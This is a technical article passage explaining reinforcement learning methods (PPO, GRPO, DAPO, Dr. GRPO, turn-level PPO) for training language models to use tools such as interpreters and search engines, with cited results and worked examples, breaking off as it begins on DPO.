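# Reinforcement learning for tool-integrated reasoning: PPO, DPO and the open problems of training language models to use tools

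## Tool use as a reinforcement learning problem

In tool-integrated reasoning, a language model calls external tools and continues from their output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Without tools, it can draw only on its training data and the text in front of it, so it makes mistakes in long calculations and lacks information about recent events. Tools fill some of these gaps. A Python interpreter can do calculations, a search engine can find information, and a company database lets the model look up or change an order. As of late 2026, tool-using agents browse the web and write and debug code, including on programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

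Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Most of the field's vocabulary predates language models, and some of it is awkward to apply when a tool writes part of the text.

### One attempt, step by step

*ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) includes a real attempt short enough to follow in full. The problem is to find $f(-2)$ by Horner's method for $f(x) = x^6 - 5x^5 + 6x^4 + x^2 + 0.3x + 2$, along with an intermediate value, $v_1$. Horner's method starts with the leading coefficient, multiplies it by $x$, adds the next coefficient, and repeats. The value $v_1$ is the result of the first round.

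The model writes a little reasoning and then a Python function. When it writes the marker that ends the code, the training system pauses the model, runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage) and pastes the result into the text. The result is an error, `TypeError: 'int' object is not subscriptable`, which means that the program tried to look up an item inside a single whole number. The model then writes that the program must store and access its results properly and produces a corrected version, which the system runs without errors. Finally, the model correctly answers that $v_1 = 1 \times (-2) - 5 = -7$ and $f(-2) = 325.4$.

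A *turn* is a stretch of text the model writes, ending in a tool call or a final answer, together with the tool's reply if there is one. This attempt has three turns: the broken program, the repaired one and the answer. The tool's reply is the *observation*, which the model reads but did not write. The full record, from the question to the final answer, is the *trajectory* or *rollout*. The *policy* is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over what to write next, so a second attempt at the same question may go differently. A simple rule compares the answer with the known solution and assigns an *outcome reward*, here +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so the failed first program does not lower the reward.

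The same loop works with other tools. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), the model sends arithmetic to a calculator, and in *Search-R1* (2025), it queries a search engine in the middle of its reasoning.

### Tokens or turns

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the learner picks an action in the current state, a transition rule determines the next state (possibly with some randomness), and a reward may follow. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit for results, describes two ways to fit a language model into this framework.

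In the token-level version, each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus every token so far. The transition just appends the new token, and the reward comes at the end. This suits a model that solves a maths problem without tools, because the visible text is nearly the whole state.

In the turn-level version, the action is everything the model writes in one turn, and the environment (whatever lies outside the model and reacts to it) returns an observation. The model sees only part of the true state, which makes this a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give a compact form. Let $a_t$ be the model's action at turn $t$, and let the history $h_t$ hold the task and every observation and action that came before $a_t$, in order. The model's choice and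 the environment's reply, $o_{t+1}$, then follow the probabilities

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{and} \quad P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The first half is the model and the second half is the world. Training adjusts $\pi$ and leaves $P$ alone.

The two descriptions are compatible, since the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The Horner attempt consists of three actions at the turn level and many more at the token level, where each token the policy generates is an action. At two points in this token sequence, the interpreter's output adds tokens to the state that the policy didn't choose.

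Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly used a simpler formulation. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe it as a degenerate single-step process, in which the model gives one response to one prompt, receives one score, and the episode ends. Their POMDP for agents allows a reward at every step and includes a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In practice, researchers often leave these features out. For example, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defines the full POMDP but maximises only the expected final reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\tau]$, where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters.

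### What tools change

When a model uses tools, some of the tokens after the prompt come from the tools rather than the policy. Including the error message above in the training loss would teach the model to imitate a Python interpreter. Li and colleagues therefore exclude tool output from the loss, a step known as observation masking, and report that training becomes much more stable.

The interpreter in the Horner example gives the same output every time it runs the same program, but a booking system may not. Two attempts with identical text up to some point can still face different records if another customer takes the last seat between them. Zhang points out that feeding the same text back to the model does not restore the environment. Finding out what would have happened after a different call requires a saved copy of the environment, which many tools do not provide.

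Tool calls also slow training. On the eight-processor machine that Li and colleagues used, an average training step took 118 seconds with no tool calls, 237 seconds when the model could make one call per attempt, and 288 seconds when it could make two, so they capped the number of calls. Outside training, some calls may be impossible to undo, and Zhu and colleagues single out financial and database operations as examples. Learning by trial and error therefore requires a sandbox where mistakes are harmless.

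Tool use also involves much longer runs. Zhang puts a typical single piece of written reasoning at between 500 and 30,000-odd tokens. Agents working with tools run for 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely pass 100,000 tokens; in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Much of the early research on training used far shorter runs, so its results are weak evidence about runs of sixty turns. Li and colleagues allowed one tool call per attempt by default. In *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which trained models to run Python on maths problems, most of the successful solutions that used the tool used it exactly once.

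### Imitation and where it stops

The obvious way to teach tool use is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example trajectories by raising the probability of each token given everything before it. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) did this for mathematics in *ToRA*. They had GPT-4 write trajectories that mixed reasoning with code, discarded any with a wrong answer or a tool error, and trained smaller models on the remaining 16,000.

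That filter is sensible, but a model trained only on clean trajectories gets no examples of error messages or of recovery from them. More generally, imitation trains a model on situations that the teacher got into, while in use the model faces situations that it got into itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Gou and colleagues addressed part of this problem. They sampled 64 new trajectories per question from their imitation-trained models, kept the valid ones, and had a larger model finish the failed ones from partway through. This is still imitation, but some of the examples now begin with the student model's own mistakes. Retraining on the enlarged set raised their 7-billion-parameter code model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 40.2% to 44.6%.

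Reinforcement learning trains the model only on text from its own attempts. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 26.7% before training, 40.9% after fine-tuning on examples that used code, and 67.0% after another 400 steps of reinforcement learning with a live interpreter. Reinforcement learning without the interpreter reached only 40.0%, after 1,080 steps. Neither the examples nor trial and error alone produced the final score, although the final model also had more training than the one that was only fine-tuned.

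Zhu and colleagues tested recovery directly by inserting a wrong action into a trajectory and letting a 4-billion-parameter model continue, with and without reinforcement learning. On FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game, the trained model went on to succeed 51.3% of the time, against 38.6% for the base model. On a multi-turn coding task, the rates were 38.5% and 22.9%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning teaches recovery, but they did not compare the trained model with one that had learned by imitation, so well-chosen examples might teach it too.

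### The policy gradient

Most of the methods in this field start from one idea: make the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the rest less likely. Written as the direction in which to move the parameters $\theta$, with a penalty added, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big] - \beta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

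Here $J$ is the quantity to increase through training. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes action $a_t$ more probable after history $h_t$, and $\hat{A}_t$ sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The actions can be tokens or whole turns. The subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the average is over trajectories the current policy produced, which is how this differs from imitation.

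$\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action or trajectory did than expected from the same starting point. Suppose the model tries the Horner question four times and gets it right three times. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 0.5 and the failure has one of −1.5. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been 1.5. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one, and a question the model always gets right doesn't change it. When there is only an outcome reward, the crudest estimate gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage, so training reinforces the broken program as much as its repair.

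The last term involves the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference is penalised. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, included such a penalty because their reward came from another neural network, and a policy that optimises too hard against a learned reward exploits its flaws. A rule that checks a number against the right answer is harder to exploit, which weakens the case for the penalty. Feng and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, and Li and colleagues dropped the term to encourage exploration.

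The two most common algorithms in this work, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), refine this formula. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

### How training came to include tools

Early work on tool use involved little or no training. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a handful of hand-written examples to prompt a frozen model to alternate between written thoughts and three actions on Wikipedia (search for a page, look up a string, finish). The method beat reasoning without tools at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that need several facts (27.4% against 29.4%), where one frequent failure was repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained the model to use tools. The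 model inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text, then was fine-tuned on that text with only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. In use, it could make at most one call per input, while *ToRA*, later the same year, used longer trajectories.

Reinforcement learning was meanwhile being used to train language models without tools. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, and then used PPO to raise the reward model's scores. Each episode was one prompt and one response. A few early projects combined reinforcement learning with tool use, including WebGPT, a 2021 web-browsing model that also used imitation learning. But the approach did not spread widely until rewards became easy to check. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) replaced the learned reward for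 maths and code with rules that check whether the final answer matches or the program passes its tests. Training a base model this way, without first fine-tuning it on examples, raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting models could not use search engines or calculators, but DeepSeek-AI expected to fix this soon because an environment for training tool use was "not hard to build".

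*Search-R1* and *ToRL*, which use reinforcement learning to train language models to use tools, appeared in March 2025, and *ReTool* followed in April. Li and colleagues trained their ToRL models without imitation, as DeepSeek-AI had done. In the first hundred steps, the share of responses that contained code rose from 40% to 80%, although the reward depended only on the answer. For ReTool, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples before starting reinforcement learning. Both approaches remain in use. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) expect production systems to combine prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning.

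## PPO, GRPO and the policy gradient when a tool writes part of the text

The policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the current policy, so following it exactly means discarding each batch of attempts after one small update. This is wasteful when every attempt runs a large model and several tools. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to get several updates from each batch without changing the policy too much. GRPO keeps most of PPO but removes the part that needs the most compute. Both algorithms assume that the policy wrote every token, so both need a correction when a tool wrote some of them.

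### How PPO limits an update

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the batch. After the first update, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ is no longer quite the same. For each token $y_t$, which follows the prompt $x$ and all the earlier text $y_{<t}$, PPO computes the importance ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more probable than it was when the model wrote it. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio corrects for the mismatch between the two policies. But if the advantage is positive, nothing in that product stops training from pushing the ratio to 5 or 50 on the strength of one lucky attempt. PPO therefore maximises

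$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer end of the range. A common choice is $\epsilon = 0.2$.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and its ratio has reached 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 and the clipped one is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which is a constant, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. If the advantage is −1 instead, the two products are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum is −1.5, and training still pushes the probability down. Clipping removes the gradient when the probability has already moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, but keeps it when the probability has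 moved in the wrong direction.

Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task the updates left the policy much worse than random. Their networks were tiny by the standards of language models, so the result suggests that some limit is necessary but gives little evidence about how large it should be. The limit is also soft, because, as Lian (2025) points out in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, the objective goes flat once a ratio has left the range and so provides no gradient to bring it back.

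The clip has an effect only if training uses a batch for more than one update or the attempts come from an older policy, because every ratio is 1 on the first update from a fresh batch. *Search-R1* makes two updates per batch, and *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training on maths problems, makes 16.

### What the critic is for

To compute the advantage, PPO needs an estimate of the expected reward at every point in the text. A second network, the critic, provides this estimate. It is usually another language model with an output layer that produces a single number, $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the reward that followed.

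The critic's predictions give a measure of how much each step improved the outlook:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, usually zero until the end, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic expects a reward of 0.3 before a search and 0.7 after the results come back. Treating the search as one step and setting $\gamma = 1$, $\delta$ is +0.4, even though the model has not yet answered the question. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes from the current step onwards, giving later ones less weight:

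$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the next change, so it has little noise but inherits all of the critic's mistakes. With both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate relies on the actual result, but it is noisy because many things after step $t$ also affected that result. *Search-R1* sets both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1.

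A good critic can therefore distinguish a promising point in an attempt from a hopeless one. But it requires a second large network, which must be trained while the policy it evaluates keeps changing.

### Replacing the critic with a group of attempts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which does without the critic. To see why this is legitimate, consider subtracting some number $b$ from the reward before computing the gradient. As long as $b$ does not depend on the token the model is about to choose, its average contribution is

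$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. Such a number is called a baseline. The choice of baseline changes how noisy the gradient is, but not what it is on average. The critic provides a different baseline at each point in the text. GRPO uses a much cruder one. It samples $G$ attempts at the same question, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and takes their average:

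$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token in attempt $i$ gets this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. GRPO averages the result over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts, and subtracts the KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

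The group average includes the attempt's own reward, so it isn't fully independent of what the model chose. This overlap only shrinks the step by a constant factor, because $R_i - \mathrm{mean}$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the average of the *other* attempts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes this equivalence but objects to dividing by the standard deviation.

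If two of eight attempts at a question succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx +1.73$ and each failure one of $(0 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx -0.58$. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets +1.73, while a sensible search whose results the model misread gets −0.58 if the attempt fails. Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have received +2.65 and the failures −0.38 each.

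If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward's difference from the mean is 0. The trainer has then run eight attempts, with all their tool calls, and gets no gradient except from the KL penalty. PPO is less affected by this problem. If the critic predicted 0.25 and the attempt failed, the attempt still contributes to the gradient, although this signal shrinks as the critic is trained on more failures on similar questions and learns to predict them.

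### Leaving the tool's text out of the loss

*Search-R1* is the clearest test of how distinguishing the model's text from the tool's affects training. Each search returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the model can take up to four actions in all. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for searching or following the format. Training used two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (which often requires facts from more than one article), and testing added five others.

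By the time an attempt reaches the trainer, it is one long sequence in which questions, reasoning and pieces of Wikipedia follow each other. Observation masking then works as follows. The system labels each token with $m_t = 1$ if the model wrote it and $m_t = 0$ if the search engine supplied it. The trainer runs the model over the entire sequence, passages included, so that the probability of each later token still depends on what the search returned. It computes ratios and advantages as usual. Then it drops the terms for retrieved tokens and divides by the number that remain:

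$$\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_{t} m_t\, \min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\Big).$$

*Search-R1* applies the same mask to the KL penalty in its GRPO version. The model still reads the passages and learns to use them, but it isn't trained to write them.

Without the mask, a successful attempt makes the model more likely to write the retrieved passages itself, and a failed one makes it less likely to, so a wrong answer trains the model against ordinary encyclopaedia prose. The resulting error need not cancel over many attempts, because the baseline's contribution is only guaranteed to average out to zero for tokens the policy sampled, and the search engine chose the retrieved tokens. *Search-R1* caps the model's responses and the retrieved content at 500 tokens each, so the search engine may supply half the text or more.

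Masking had a large effect. With PPO and a 7-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy over the seven test sets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.303 and 0.262. Masking helped the larger model on all seven sets but made the smaller one slightly worse on two of the hardest, Musique and Bamboogle, although the researchers describe the advantage as consistent. The 7-billion model still learned something useful without masking, since it scored higher than both the untrained model given the retrieved passages up front (0.304) and the model trained with reinforcement learning but no search engine (0.276). The 3-billion model trained without masking scored below the 0.270 that its untrained version reached when given the passages.

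The search projects *R1-Searcher* (2025) and *R-Search* (2025) also mask retrieved documents, but *R-Search* deliberately keeps the loss on the "evidence" that the model writes after reading them. A summary of a document belongs in the loss because the model chose its words, even if all the facts in it came from the tool.

In practice, the mask requires an accurate record of which tokens the model wrote. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026), the program that runs the attempts sends the trainer a mask and a recorded probability for each token, so the trainer works the same way whichever tools are used. Sending plain text is riskier. Turning it back into tokens can split it in different places, and then the mask and probabilities no longer line up with what the model wrote. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu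 AI, describes a component that avoids this by passing the original tokens through.

### Repairs to GRPO

*DAPO* reports that an initial run of plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter base model reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. The policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly. For some questions the attempts in a group became nearly identical, so they would usually all succeed or all fail.

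*DAPO* attributes part of this to the clip. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. The clip therefore restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. *DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push rare tokens towards zero.

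*DAPO* also drops uninformative groups, those in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling questions until the batch is full. It changes how the loss averages over tokens as well. GRPO averages within each attempt first, so a token in a 1,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token attempt. *DAPO* sums the losses of all the tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens, which gives each token the same weight.

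The reported gains came from adding these changes one after another, along with two changes to the treatment of attempts that run over the length limit:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore attempts cut off at the limit | 36% |
| + looser upper clip | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + token-level averaging | 42% |
| + drop uninformative groups | 50% |

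Each row builds on the previous ones, so the last change might have added fewer than eight points if it had come first. Lian compared the algorithms on a number game called Countdown and then on general reasoning tests, found no benefit from dropping groups, and got the best results with that feature off. Neither experiment involved tools. With tools, sampling extra groups uses more resources, because each discarded attempt has already made its tool calls. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because training has to wait for the slowest attempts anyway, but if the search engine charges per query, the extra queries still add to the bill.

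GRPO divides by the length of the attempt and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues object to both divisions, and their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes them.

Their case against dividing by length is the more practical one. In the eight-attempt example, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a failed attempt of 100 tokens and 0.00058 for one of 1,000 tokens, so training drifts towards long wrong answers. Among successes, the bias favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its responses kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, responses did not keep growing in this way, and wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. This matters when reading other results, because researchers often take growing length as a sign that a model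 is learning to reason. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. In tool use, the length that counts is usually the number of tokens the model wrote, so by the same logic, adding more queries to a failed attempt reduces its penalty per token.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes which questions matter. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect exactly for large groups. If $p$ is the model's chance of success on a question, Dr. GRPO increases the average of $p$, and GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The weight on a small improvement is the derivative of this,

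$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$. GRPO therefore puts extra weight on questions the model almost never or almost always gets right. Whether that is a flaw depends on the aim. Extra weight on nearly hopeless questions might be just what one wants for hard tool-use tasks, whereas extra weight on nearly perfect ones is harder to defend.

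Removing the standard deviation still leaves the advantage estimate biased. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) considers only groups with mixed results, since the others provide no learning signal. Suppose the model's true success rate on a question is 10% and each group has eight attempts. About 43% of groups contain no success and drop out. In those that remain, the average success rate is about 17.6%, so the question looks easier than it is and a success gets too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. The correctly normalised advantage of a success would be 3, but a group of eight can produce at most 2.65. Larger groups reduce the bias but require more attempts.

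### Updating whole turns instead of tokens

All of these methods treat a trajectory as a string of tokens, some of them masked out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this makes values needlessly hard for the critic to predict. Most steps add a single token to the text, but the step at the end of a turn adds a whole web page. They suspect that the critic averages over these two situations and predicts neither well.

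Their turn-PPO uses the turn-level description of the task instead. The importance ratio for turn $n$ is the product of the ratios of its tokens,

$$\rho_n = \prod_{t \in \text{turn } n} \rho_t,$$

and GAE takes one step per turn. The critic makes its prediction after reading the latest observation, just before the model starts to write. All the tokens in a turn then share an advantage, while different turns in one attempt can have different advantages, which plain GRPO does not allow.

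The change has a large effect on clipping. If each of 200 tokens in a turn has a ratio of 1.001, each change is negligible under token-level PPO. Turn-PPO uses the product of the ratios, 1.22, and clips the entire turn if the advantage is positive. Li and colleagues observed far more clipping with turn-PPO and regard it as protection against unstable updates, but it also means the model learns nothing further from those turns in that batch. They mention the geometric mean of the token ratios (1.001 in this case) as a milder alternative to the product.

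Discounting also becomes more useful when each step is a turn rather than a token. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 tokens away shrinks to 0.00004 of its value, but a reward ten turns away shrinks only to 0.90. Li and colleagues had to fix both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ at 1 for token-level PPO, but could tune them for turn-level PPO and chose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$.

The comparison used two tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model searches for a product, chooses options and buys it. In Sokoban, a puzzle, the model pushes boxes, and some moves cannot be undone. The scores are average rewards, and "crash" means the training run failed.

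| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning on | crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Whether the method had a critic made the biggest difference. Moving from tokens to turns helped noticeably on Sokoban, but the WebShop gains of 0.01 to 0.03 are too small to rely on without repeated runs. Li and colleagues also tried to stop GRPO from crashing in the WebShop setting where it crashed most. Removing the standard deviation or the KL penalty made no difference, and using more questions with fewer attempts each only delayed the crash. They acknowledge that two text environments and models of up to 7 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a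 general conclusion.

Another turn-level method, from *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), cuts each trajectory into one training example per turn, with the earlier dialogue as the prompt. Step-level variants of GRPO keep the group comparison but apply it to individual steps.

### PPO or GRPO

The best-known argument for GRPO is that it uses less memory than PPO because it has no critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, counts three sets of model weights for PPO (policy, reference policy and critic) and two for GRPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO doesn't need the reference policy either, so only the policy remains.

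Critics are also hard to tune. Li and colleagues found that theirs needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's and that small deviations could ruin a training run. *Search-R1* used a factor of ten. But *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains tool-using models with both algorithms, sets the two rates equal, so the rule is apparently not universal. Long trajectories make the critic's task harder, because from an early turn it must predict the result of dozens of later tool calls.

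GRPO is simpler than PPO, but it needs more attempts per question and its training signal is noisier. In one of Li and colleagues' set-ups, a batch of 32 attempts covered 32 different questions with PPO and only two with GRPO. GRPO's baseline, the average reward of the group, also reflects only the start of the task. Ten turns later, the attempts may have received quite different replies from their tools, so comparing their final rewards mixes the quality of the model's choices with luck in the tools' replies.

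*Search-R1* gives the most direct comparison on a real tool. The figures are average accuracy over the seven test sets. An "instruct" model has already been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 |

GRPO scored about 0.01 higher in three of the four comparisons, and PPO scored 0.08 higher in the other. GRPO learned faster at first, because PPO's critic needs time to warm up, but GRPO's reward later collapsed, while PPO stayed stable. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps and went back to the last stable one when training diverged. GRPO's scores may therefore come from a shorter period of successful training, and anyone who didn't notice the collapse in time would get lower scores.

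The same team varied the group size on the 7-billion-parameter base model. Accuracy was 0.350 with five attempts per question, 0.363 with three and 0.410 with one. With only one attempt, there is no group to compare against, and the method reduces to a plain policy gradient. This result is odd, since a larger group gives a better baseline. Lian found that larger groups made training more accurate and more stable, and Li and colleagues saw gains from them as long as GRPO didn't crash. The most likely explanation is that larger groups in *Search-R1* sped up learning but also made training collapse sooner. The choice of algorithm only partly explains gradient explosions and other causes of collapse.

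GRPO can't compute any advantage until every attempt in the group has finished, which causes delays in long tool-use runs, where one attempt may make three calls and another fifty. Many systems now train asynchronously, generating new attempts while the policy is still updating. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the finished attempts become more out of date while they wait for the slowest one. PPO avoids this wait because it needs only one attempt per question.

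Despite all this, GRPO and its variants are the usual choice. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on agents. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) first fine-tunes travel-planning agents on 1,198 successful examples, then trains them with GRPO by default, using groups of eight runs and a budget of 60 tool calls. Long runs therefore don't rule out GRPO, at least when the model is already competent before reinforcement learning starts.

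Laboratories that release their models' weights also disclose some of their methods. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from JetBrains, describes a GRPO variant that includes most of the repairs. It uses separate upper and lower clipping limits, averages over all tokens, and generates about 1.5 times as many attempts as it needs so that it can discard groups with identical rewards. It also omits the KL penalty, which recent large open systems have generally dropped, according to the report, and corrects for small differences between the probabilities that the generating and training programs compute for the same model. *GLM-5* reports fully asynchronous training on coding and search tasks. Its importance ratio compares the current policy directly with the probabilities recorded during the attempt, so the system doesn't have to keep old copies of the model. The ratio is clipped on both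 sides.

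## DPO on whole tool-use trajectories

PPO and GRPO need new attempts, and therefore new tool calls, throughout training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can instead learn from a stored set of pairs, each with a better and a worse output for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single responses such as summaries and chat replies. DPO has the same goal as the reinforcement learning of Ouyang and colleagues but doesn't need a separate reward model or a critic. It also works on trajectories that include tool replies, but its theory then holds only if the tools meet a certain condition.

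### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output and $r(x,y)$ its reward. The goal is to maximise the average reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

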